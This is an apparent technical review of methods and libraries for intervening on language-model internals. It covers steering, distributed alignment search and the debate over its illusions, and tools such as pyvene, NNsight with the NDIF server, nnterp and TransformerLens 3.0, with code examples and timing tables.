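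Researchers usually compute a steering vector for the residual stream by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set. *LocUS* (2026) argues that this vector captures every difference between the two sets. If the polite examples are also longer, for instance, steering towards politeness may make answers longer too. To avoid this, LocUS defines a subspace using words related to the target concept. It edits only the heads that align unusually well with that subspace, and only the matching part of each.

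*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses direct logit attribution to choose heads that matter when instructions conflict. In some settings, steering only the heads this method left out gave worse results than no steering. Choosing heads by a full gradient, which also counts their effects through later layers, worked about as well as attribution but took much more compute.

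*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) presents contrary evidence from trained vectors that reproduce reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. If such a vector shifts the value at every position by the same amount, it acts like a value bias, and the heads only pass it on. A vector trained directly on the residual stream after the attention layer reached 38.8% accuracy, the same as one that entered before that layer. In a second comparison, both reached 19.9%. The paper suggests that the vector either bypasses attention or works through several heads together.

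These results favour choosing heads carefully over editing all of them, but they don't show that head edits beat a well-chosen vector in the residual stream. A fair test would adjust both edits until each caused the same increase in loss on ordinary text, then compare the gains.

### Learning which direction to swap

ITI chooses heads by how well a probe can read them, but the model may not use what the probe reads. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses a direction by the effect of swapping it.

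The researcher starts with a hypothesis in the form of a small program. For the indirect object task, it might first work out whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name. DAS looks for the part of an activation that holds the program's intermediate value. It takes a base prompt and a source prompt that differ in that value, and replaces part of the base activation b with the corresponding part of the source activation s:

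$$\mathrm{new} = b + R^{\top}(Rs - Rb)$$

The rows of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each dimension of the subspace. Rb and Rs are the coordinates of the activations b and s in that subspace, and R^⊤ converts their difference back to the original coordinates. When R has one row, this is the directional edit from the discussion of addresses above.

Take b = (3, 1), s = (1, 5) and the direction (1, 1)/√2:

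1. The coordinate of b is (3 + 1)/√2 = 4/√2, and that of s is (1 + 5)/√2 = 6/√2.
2. The difference is 2/√2.
3. Multiplying it by the direction gives (1, 1).
4. Adding this to b gives (4, 2).

The new vector's entries have the source's sum, 6, and the base's difference, 2. Swapping a single entry would have given (1, 1) or (3, 5), neither of which has both.

Geiger and colleagues show why this matters with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. The units hold (−0.34, 0.94) for inputs (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for inputs (1, 1). Replacing the first input's value in the (0, 1) case with its value from the (1, 1) case should change the answer to "true". Copying only the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Swapping along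 the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28) and the correct answer, because the network represents each input separately along a direction that spans both units.

To find R, DAS runs many such swaps and compares the model's output with what the hypothesised program would produce. Gradient descent then adjusts R, while the model's weights stay fixed. The final score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the program's output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many dimensions to swap, which the original method leaves to trial and error. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version that replaces the rotation with any learned invertible function.

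Geiger and colleagues got perfect scores on two tasks. In the first, a small network classified whether two pairs of items matched in the same way, with both pairs equal or both unequal. In the second, a language model classified whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word. The scores alone did not show that the two models represented these relations differently, and it took further tests to find this out. The small network had a value for "these two are equal" that was separate from the items themselves, while the language model's apparent value for "dog implies mammal" was the two words stored side by side.

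### pyvene

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, introduced a library in which the user describes an edit as data instead of writing a hook. It attaches its own hooks to an existing PyTorch model, so it doesn't rebuild or convert the weights. This example sets one number to zero, in head 3 of layer 5 at position 6:

```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "head_attention_value_output",
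    "unit": "h.pos",
    "intervention_type": pv.ZeroIntervention,
})
pv_gpt2 = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

_, output = pv_gpt2(
    base=tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt"),
    unit_locations={"base": pv.GET_LOC((3, 6))},
    subspaces=[0],
)
```

The component is the head output. The unit "h.pos" specifies a location by head and position, and GET_LOC supplies the two numbers. The last argument selects the first of the head's 64 entries, and omitting it silences the whole head at that position. For a DAS edit, the user changes the intervention type to LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention, sets low_rank_dimension to 1 and supplies a source prompt. The library then learns the direction.

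This format lets a researcher save an edit, including any learned directions, and publish it on Hugging Face for others to load. Trainable edits are built in, so users don't have to write the rotation themselves. Several edits can run in one pass or feed into one another. For example, the configuration for path patching from layer 4 of GPT-2 in Wu (2024), *Introduction to pyvene*, has 16 entries, one for the edited component and 15 for the later outputs to hold fixed. Wu and colleagues used about 20 lines of code to reproduce a well-known experiment on where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

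The library also counts how many times each hook has run, so it can edit a single step of a recurrent network, which is hard with ordinary hooks, or a particular token while a language model generates text.

But in the example, the saved file doesn't specify which head and position to edit. Those are arguments to the run, so a colleague who loads the file also needs them, along with any source prompts the edit uses. The format is also awkward for edits that depend on what the model does, such as silencing a head only when it attends to the first token. Users can write a function for this, but in the tutorial Wu promises saving and loading only for the supported built-in types.

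Locations can be confusing too. An edit with two source prompts takes nested lists such as [1, 3], with levels for the edit, the text and the unit. Positions count from 0, so location 3 in "The capital of Spain is" is "Spain", the fourth token, though it is labelled the third in comments in the paper's code. Using pyvene with a new type of model requires a table linking pyvene's component names to the model's own modules. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that supporting complex edits makes pyvene less computationally efficient.

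They used the library to compare DAS with probes on the model Pythia-6.9B. The prompts had the form "John walked because", which the model should continue with "he", or with "she" after a female name. A linear probe could read the gender with 100% accuracy from almost every layer and position. DAS found far fewer places where swapping one direction changed the pronoun. This is a reason for caution about ITI, which uses probes to choose heads.

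### A swap through a dormant pathway

DAS doesn't rely on probes, but it can mislead in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use the chosen direction. The direction may combine two parts:

- a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output;
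- a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally has the same value in both prompts.

Swapping the disconnected part or the dormant part alone changes nothing. When the two form one direction, the difference in the disconnected part moves the activation along the whole direction, including the dormant part.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x unchanged. The hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit does not affect the output, the second is normally zero, and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the swap leaves the third unit unchanged.

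Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small by training DAS to find a direction that encodes the position of the names in the indirect object task. They chose the MLP in layer 8 because it lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. This MLP computes 3,072 numbers and projects them down to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They could therefore split the learned direction exactly into a disconnected part and a remainder. For comparison, they trained DAS on the residual stream after layer 8, where they defined the disconnected part as the part that the name movers' queries can't read.

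| What they swapped | Fall in the correct name's lead | Predictions changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

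The lead is the logit difference between the two names, so a fall of 100% makes their logits equal. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly increased the correct name's lead. The residual-stream direction passed the same test. It was also similar to the direction that most changes where the name movers attend, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

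Another possible reading of the MLP result is that the layer does contain two signals about position, which normally cancel out and which the swap separates. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components exchanging information through the residual stream. They advise using DAS on the residual stream, which all information at a position has to pass through, and checking how the model writes and reads any direction it finds.

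They did not demonstrate the problem inside an attention head. A head's slice of the output matrix expands 64 numbers to 768, so it need not discard any of them. This usually rules out the split used for the MLP. The general risk remains, because a head can still write to directions that later layers don't use on a given task.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a distributed representation can vary along directions that the next layer ignores, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine one not to. They think the swaps reveal how the network is structured.

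They also argue that the test can reject a direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, but the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because lowering the second unit by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, swapping along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along only the remainder raises it to 1.8, so four-fifths of the effect disappears.

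This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the swapped output 5, which fully preserves the effect. A footnote in the reply says that Makelov and colleagues' code does this rescaling, but wrongly claims that it would make the loss even larger. Rescaling also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because the network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer matters, and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, more than the genuine one. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions here, but the example can't show whether the test works in a larger network.

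The two sides largely agree on the GPT-2 numbers but interpret them differently. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and conclude that DAS found nothing there. They warn that a large percentage fall in the correct name's lead can be trivial. For example, if the name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead falls by half. This warning about the measure is fair, but the average lead in this task was about 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so an edit to one can matter without changing the prediction.

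Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction to change each fact, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If a direction is trained and tested on the same pair of prompts, training may only fit it to produce the desired answer. This objection does not apply to the indirect object experiment, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

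The reply also reports how much a direction in a single head can do. Wu and colleagues trained DAS to find the same name position at different places in layer 8:

| Place | Swaps giving the expected answer |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | about 11% |
| Any single head output | 0% |
| Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together | less than 20% |
| Output of the attention layer | about 48% |
| Residual stream after the layer | about 70% |

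In a joint search across the layer, the score fell most when either head 8.6 or head 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, was left out. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many heads. But their score counts only swaps that change the prediction, so a head that cut the lead by 40% would also score zero. The results show that one direction in a single head isn't enough to change the answer, but the head may still carry some information about position. For this variable, editing a direction in the residual stream is more effective than editing one in a single head.

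Both sides accept that DAS can find useful directions in the residual stream, but they disagree about whether a swap that works through an otherwise unused route reveals something about the model or creates it. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden units of their small network would turn the "illusory" direction into the genuine one. But they argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, and that these are separate parts with different functions. The answer therefore depends partly on whether one accepts heads and MLPs as the natural units of explanation.

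### Learned subspaces on the benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a track for this kind of search. An entry consists of a location in the model and a featurizer, a function that re-expresses the activation there as a set of features. The benchmark swaps the features that are supposed to hold a given variable and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, did no better than using the activations' individual entries. However, DAS trains on examples of the variable it has to find, while a sparse autoencoder normally learns its features without information about the task. The result favours DAS for testing a specific hypothesis, but DAS can't find a variable that the researcher hasn't thought of.

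*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial further improvements from competition entries that used nonlinear functions during training. More flexible functions can find variables that don't lie along a straight line, but they also have more ways to produce the right output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues' test can't directly check for this, because it splits one fixed direction into two parts and a nonlinear featurizer may have no such direction.

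## Intervening on unmodified models, on one's own machine or a shared server, 2024–2026

By 2024, TransformerLens lagged behind new model releases because someone had to reimplement each architecture for it. Model size was a separate obstacle. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB at 16 bits each, so loading them requires at least eleven 80 GB data-centre GPUs.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference, introduced a library and a shared server. The library, NNsight, reads and edits activations in the original PyTorch model. The server, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), runs NNsight experiments on models too large for the user's own hardware.

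Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers cited in the 2024 survey by Ferrando and colleagues, noting the largest open model each paper studied and that model's score on MMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40%. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a growing gap, but in between the ratio rose as high as 67.7 and fell back to 4.8. A lack of hardware doesn't explain the whole gap, because someone who needs thousands of patched runs may choose a small model even when a large one is available.

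### Recording an experiment

NNsight first wraps the model by creating an object called an Envoy for every module. The Envoys are arranged in the same tree as the modules, and each has an .input and an .output. At this stage the model can be a shell that has the shapes of its weights but not their values, so a laptop can hold the shell of a model too large for it to run.

The user then opens a tracing block and writes ordinary PyTorch code inside it. In the 2025 design, this code computed nothing at first. Reading .output returned a placeholder, and any operation on a placeholder recorded a step and returned another placeholder. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes .save() as the way to get from these virtual tensors to the concrete ones available after the block.

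The record is the intervention graph. Let V be the values in the model's computation and A its operations, and let V′ and A′ be the values and operations that the user adds. Two sets of connections join the parts:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The connections in G, called getters, carry values from the model into the user's operations, and those in S, called setters, carry the results back. To silence head 3 of layer 5 in GPT-2 small, a getter takes the joined head outputs, the user's operations set that head's 64 of the 768 entries to zero, and a setter passes the edited vector to the output projection. The combined graph must not contain a loop. Because layer 9 depends on layer 5, replacing an activation in layer 5 with a value from layer 9 takes two runs.

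When the block ends, NNsight attaches PyTorch hooks to the modules that the code used and runs the model. Each hook executes the part of the graph that depends on its module. NNsight then removes the hooks so that none can affect the next baseline run. It deletes each intermediate value once no later operation needs it, unless the user has called .save() on it, whereas run_with_cache in TransformerLens keeps intermediate values by default.

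In one example from the paper, setting three MLP neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines with PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight. But NNsight recorded operations to run later, so activations had no values inside the block. Users could check shapes with tensors that had no contents, but couldn't print an activation or use its value to decide what to do next. Loops also needed special versions, and one of the paper's training examples imports a replacement for Python's built-in list function.

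### From placeholders to real tensors

Later versions of NNsight drop the placeholders. According to the developer guide in NNsight's repository, the library now extracts the code in the block before Python can run it, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread. When the code accesses a module's output, the thread waits until the model reaches that module. A hook then passes the actual tensor to the thread, and the model pauses until the thread requests another value or finishes.

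This lets the user print activations and branch on them. For example, one ordinary if statement can limit an edit to cases where a head's output is unusually large, whereas such conditional edits are awkward in pyvene. But the code has to access layers in the order the model runs them. If it reads layer 5 first, it can't then access layer 2, because the model has already run that layer.

The syntax has also changed, so examples from the paper need care. They load models with `LanguageModel`, while the package description of NNsight 0.8.4 uses `TransformersModel`. Some older examples read a saved result through `.value`, which the current ones don't use. The paper is also inconsistent about a module's input. One example treats `.input` as a tensor, while another uses `.input[0][0]` to get the tensor.

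The most dangerous difference is in a layer's output. In the paper's Llama examples, a block returned a tuple, so `.output[0]` meant the residual stream for all texts. In the current examples, a block returns a plain tensor, so `.output[0]` means the first text in the batch. The old line `layer.output[0][:] = 0` still runs without an error, but with several texts it now zeroes only the first. This is a lasting drawback of working on the original model, because the shape of an activation depends on the model's own code, which can change between releases.

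### One head at one position

Here is the edit to head 3 of layer 5 at position 6, for a ten-token text:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(text):          # text: ten tokens
    proj = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj
    heads = proj.input.clone().view(1, 10, 12, 64)
    heads[:, 6, 3, :] = 0
    proj.input = heads.view(1, 10, 768)
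    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The first call to `view` splits the 768 entries that enter the output projection, `c_proj`, into 12 heads of 64 entries each. The next line sets one head's entries at one position to zero. The last edit rejoins the heads and passes the result to `c_proj`, so the model uses the edited values in the rest of its computation.

In TransformerLens, the same activation is already divided into heads at `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`, so `z[:, 6, 3, :] = 0` zeroes head 3 at position 6. With NNsight, the user has to know that the concatenated head outputs are the input to `c_proj`, how many heads there are, and how wide each one is. In Llama models, the corresponding module is `self_attn.o_proj`, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of width 128.

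A wrong reshape can go unnoticed. On GPT-2, view(1, 10, 16, 48) runs without error because 16 × 48 is also 768, but index 3 then covers entries 144 to 191, which are three-quarters of head 2, instead of head 3.

The two edits also have different effects when TransformerLens loads GPT-2 with its default settings, because only the NNsight edit then removes the head's value bias as well. Neither result is wrong, but if a paper reports "zero ablation" without naming the tool, readers can't tell which one the researchers measured.

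To keep the head silent while the model writes new text, the edit has to run at every step:

```python
with model.generate(text, max_new_tokens=5) as tracer:
    for step in tracer.iter[:5]:
        proj = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj
        proj.input[:, :, 192:256] = 0
    ids = tracer.result.save()
```

The first step processes the whole prompt, and each later step normally processes one new token, so the fixed view(1, 10, 12, 64) from the first example would fail at the second step. The range 192:256 works for any number of positions.

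NNsight can also apply edits to several prompts in one pass, with a separate block for each prompt that can access only that prompt's rows of the batch. For experiments that need only early layers, the user can stop the run partway. NDIF's *nnsight best practices* gives the usual speedup as two to five times, though this depends on how much of the model is skipped.

### Source tracing

The attention pattern is harder to reach than the input to c_proj, because in many models it is only a local variable in a forward function. A simplified version looks like this:

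```python
def forward(self, x):
    q, k, v = split_heads(self.c_attn(x))
    scores = matmul(q, k.transpose(-1, -2)) / 8
    pattern = softmax(mask(scores), dim=-1)
    z = matmul(pattern, v)
    return self.c_proj(join_heads(z))
```

NNsight's source tracing lets users access the individual function calls in such code through an attribute called .source. It works on the text of the forward function and labels each call, such as softmax_0 for the first call to softmax. The user can then read or replace that call's output as if it were a module's. In this example, the output of softmax_0 is the attention pattern, and the second matmul returns the head outputs before they are joined. Printing the module's .source shows which calls are available.

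The labels are specific to one version of the model code. If a new release moves the attention computation into a helper function, softmax_0 no longer exists at the old place and the experiment stops with an error. If the release instead adds an earlier softmax call, softmax_0 refers to something else and the user gets no warning. Anyone who publishes such an experiment therefore has to state the exact version of the model code as well as the weights.

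Source tracing also can't reveal values that the code never creates, such as the attention pattern in fast attention implementations. These replace the scores, softmax and second multiplication with one call to a fused kernel, which returns the head outputs without storing the pattern. To read or edit the pattern, the user has to load the model with a slower implementation that computes it explicitly. In nnterp, a library built on NNsight, the user requests attention probabilities when loading the model, as described in its *Advanced Features* documentation.

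An example there removes all attention to the first token and rescales each row of the pattern to sum to one. In a model like GPT-2, the first position can attend only to itself, so its row becomes all zeros. Rescaling that row divides zero by zero, which produces "not a number" values that later layers spread to every position. Applying the edit only from the second row onward avoids this.

### graphpatch and TDHook

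The library graphpatch reaches the same inner values by using PyTorch's compiler to turn the model's code into a graph of operations with named intermediate tensors. The user attaches a ready-made patch to a name, for instance one that writes zeros or records the value, so an edit to the attention scores takes the same form as an edit to a layer's output. This works only as far as the compiler can process the model, and the names still depend on the model's code.

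TDHook, from 2025, is more useful for models that have several inputs and outputs or consist of several networks, as is common in reinforcement learning, because it keeps activations in a TensorDict, a PyTorch dictionary of named tensors. It also includes methods for probing and attribution, which a researcher can combine with interventions in one pipeline. To read or edit a single attention head, the user still has to find the right module and divide its input into heads.

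For work on attention heads in an ordinary language model, graphpatch is an alternative to source tracing, while TDHook's advantages are mostly for other kinds of work. Only NNsight comes with a public server for models that users can't load themselves.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Northeastern University developed NDIF with the Delta supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. To move an experiment there, the user adds remote=True to the tracing block. In the design that the paper describes, the experiment then goes through these steps:

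1. NNsight translates the intervention graph into JSON, a text format, and sends it with the prompt.
2. The server puts the request in a queue for the chosen model, which is already in memory.
3. If the model is split across several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph.
4. When an edit needs a tensor whose parts are on different GPUs, the server gathers the parts, applies the edit to the complete tensor and splits it again.
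5. The server sends back only the values that the user marked with .save().

The fourth step lets a user edit heads with the same offsets as on a single machine. Large models often keep different heads of a layer on different GPUs, so without this step, a user would have to find out which GPU holds head 3 before editing it.

Downloading results can be slow, so it is worthwhile to do as much as possible on the server. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so its head outputs for a 1,024-token text contain about 2.1 billion numbers, or 4.2 GB. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the paper's tests, they would take 70 seconds to download. If the user computes a logit difference inside the block, the server returns only one number. A session can also combine several runs in one request, so the second run can use activations from the first without them leaving the server.

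Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues keep one copy of each model in memory that all users share. This saves memory, but in the version they tested, requests ran one after another. They simulated 1 to 100 users at once, each requesting the output of a random layer of Llama-3.1-8B on a prompt of at most 24 tokens. The median waiting time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waiting times became less predictable. They planned to let users share a single forward pass, with each experiment confined to its own rows of the batch.

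Sharing a model is safe only if one user's experiment can't alter it for the next. Anthropic's Garcon ran whatever code a researcher attached, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF first relied on the graph, which lists operations for the server to carry out and applies to a single run. Users can't change the shared weights, so they work with a copy of the parameters instead. The argument that graphs make sharing safe applies better to the recorded graphs of 2025 than to the current NNsight, which runs ordinary Python. A server that accepts such code has to restrict it in some other way.

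Users are also limited to the models that NDIF hosts. NDIF's *NNsight* lists various sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models, and access requires a free key. If a model requires the developer's permission, users must have it on Hugging Face, because NNsight downloads the model's configuration from there. Closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude are unavailable, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that the companies could offer this kind of access without releasing their weights. The server code is public, so an institution with enough GPUs can host other models for its own researchers.

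### Loading and patching times

For their speed tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched activations in a batch of 32 sentences from the indirect object task. They first compared four libraries on one machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. One of the libraries, baukit, is a small set of tools for reading and editing activations with hooks.

| Library | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
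|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

They conclude that the libraries are about equally fast, except that TransformerLens takes roughly three times as long to load a model, probably because it converts the weights. They don't mention that, in the table, patching with TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long on GPT-2 XL. On the two larger models, patching was slightly faster with TransformerLens than with the other libraries, so its reimplementation isn't slow in general. For most experiments, these differences matter less than whether the library supports the model.

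The second comparison ran the same patching task with NNsight on the researcher's own allocation of a cluster and through NDIF:

| Model | Load, own allocation | Set up, NDIF | Patch, own allocation | Patch, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
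| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

OPT is a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. The paper reports faster runtimes on NDIF for models with at least 3 billion parameters, but its detailed figures don't support this. Patching alone was slower on NDIF at every size tested. With loading time included, NDIF was already faster at 1.3 billion parameters, at 1.04 seconds against 1.31.

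The time NDIF saves depends on the number of runs. For a researcher with suitable GPUs, running Llama-3.1-70B locally takes about 43 seconds longer to set up than using NDIF but 0.38 seconds less per batch, so the local version takes less total time after about 114 batches. A full search over heads and positions can need more than that. Other users' requests would also add to NDIF's times. NDIF mainly benefits people who have no machine that could load the model.

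Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. To compare it with NDIF, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of both on a server with one Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU. The two were about equally fast at ordinary remote inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals has to send the residual stream to the user's computer for editing and then receive the result back, while NDIF makes the edit on the server.

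Petals is also poorly suited to work on individual attention heads. It sends the user only the vectors that pass between layers, and by that point the head outputs have already merged into the residual stream. To edit one head, a researcher would have to run that head's layer on their own computer and the other layers on the Petals network.

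## One set of names for many model families, 2025–2026

NNsight gives access to the original model, with its parts named as the model's developers named them. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a script written for one fails on the other. TransformerLens had uniform names because it rebuilt every model in its own code, which took work for each new family and could introduce small numerical differences. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) described the choice between these approaches as a trade-off between correctness and usability, and argued that the trade-off isn't fundamental.

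By 2026, developers on both sides had settled on the same compromise of leaving Hugging Face's code in place and putting a layer of common names over it. This mostly works for whole layers but works less well for single heads, because model families compute attention differently and renaming doesn't remove those differences.

### A tuple that became a tensor

The original code can change as well as the names. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple with the residual stream as its first item. Since then it has returned the tensor itself. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. According to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, the same release cut the standard Llama model files to 500 lines to make them more readable. Such a clean-up can break code that uses the model's internals, even though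 it doesn't affect people who only call the model.

Code that edits `layer.output[0]`, as in the earlier NNsight example, now changes only the first prompt in the batch. If a steering vector is added this way to a batch of 32, its average effect is about 1/32 of what was intended. The old and new releases give the same result on a single prompt, so a quick test with one prompt wouldn't reveal the error.

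### nnterp

Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin wrapper around NNsight. When it loads a model, it renames the main modules using a scheme close to Llama's. In GPT-2, for example, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. The old names still work. For a model that nnterp doesn't recognise, the user supplies a short table with the model's own names for its layers, attention, MLP, final normalisation and output matrix.

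Renaming a layer doesn't change what it returns, so `model.layers[5].output` may be a tensor or a tuple containing it, depending on the model. nnterp therefore adds accessors such as `model.layers_output[5]`, which always read and write the tensor. It has similar accessors for the inputs and outputs of attention layers and MLPs.

nnterp also runs tests every time it loads a model. They check that

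- module outputs have the expected shapes;
- the attention weights in each row sum to 1, if the user has asked for access to them;
- an intervention changes the model's output;
- skipping layers preserves causality.

Dumas reports that these tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. He calls them sanity checks, not guarantees. For instance, if a hook returned the right attention patterns with the heads in the wrong order, every row would still sum to 1 and the shape would still be correct.

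The paper gives its coverage as 16 architecture families and more than 50 model variants in the abstract, 21 families in the main text, and 26 model classes in an appendix. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a family, since the 26 classes include four for different versions of Google's Gemma. The package description for version 1.3.0 gives no number. For a researcher interested in a particular model, the load-time tests are a better guide than any of these counts.

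In 2025, nnterp had no accessors for queries, keys and values. *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, which describes version 1.3.0, still lists them among the features Dumas would like others to contribute. Head outputs have no accessor either, and an attention layer adds the heads together before returning its output.

Attention patterns are an exception, and they offer a way to silence a head without knowing its offset:

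```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2", enable_attention_probs=True)

with model.trace(text):                    # ten tokens
    probs = model.attention_probabilities[5].clone()
    probs[:, 3, 6, :] = 0                  # [1, 12, 10, 10]
    model.attention_probabilities[5] = probs
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

Head 3 outputs zero at position 6 because all its weights there are set to zero. The same lines work for any supported model that has a layer 5 and a head 3. But like the old head_mask argument, this can only remove or scale the head's output. To insert an average or a value from another prompt, the user has to go back to NNsight and edit the input of the output projection.

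Access to the attention patterns relies on NNsight's source tracing, so it also needs the slower form of attention and can break with a new Transformers release. As of the 2025 paper, this access was unfinished for four model classes, including the one for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

### The bridge in TransformerLens 3.0

TransformerLens arrived at the same design from the opposite starting point. Larson (2026) announced the new version in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026, two months after he took over from Meyer as main maintainer. The new version's central component, TransformerBridge, loads the Hugging Face model and wraps it.

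For each architecture, someone writes an adapter that maps Hugging Face's modules to a small set of general components: embedding, block, attention, MLP and normalisation. The bridge then gives every model hook points with the same names. For example, the input of layer 5 is always `blocks.5.hook_in`, whatever Hugging Face calls the layer. Functions such as `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` take the same arguments as before, so much existing code only has to change where it loads the model. The old `HookedTransformer` class still works in version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

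Keeping the native model can make large searches slower. HookedTransformer could start a run partway through, so a researcher testing many patches in layer 9 could save the input to that layer and skip layers 0 to 8 each time. The bridge can't do this, although it can stop a run early. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, Hugging Face's own code runs the loop over layers, and working around it would be fragile or could corrupt the model's state.

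The bridge also doesn't leave everything to the native code. A module's forward function normally keeps the attention scores to itself, so to offer hooks on them the library recomputes attention in code of its own for many models. The dilemma that Dumas described therefore returns on a smaller scale, inside the attention layer. Commit notes in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* record several errors in this recomputed attention, all since fixed:

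- Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 encodes position by rotating neighbouring entries of each query and key. The bridge paired the entries as Llama does, and the logits were off by as much as 13.6.
- For models with DeepSeek's type of attention, the bridge read a setting for the same choice but never applied it. On the model that exposed this, one component's output differed by about 0.005.
- The wrappers were stuck in training mode, so dropout stayed on in the recomputed attention. Models with dropout in their settings gave different results each time they ran.

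A user would easily notice an error of 13.6 logits but could miss one of 0.005, or mistake random dropout for a head's small effect. Running the same text twice without edits reveals the dropout. To find the other errors, the user has to compare the bridge's logits with those of a freshly loaded Hugging Face copy.

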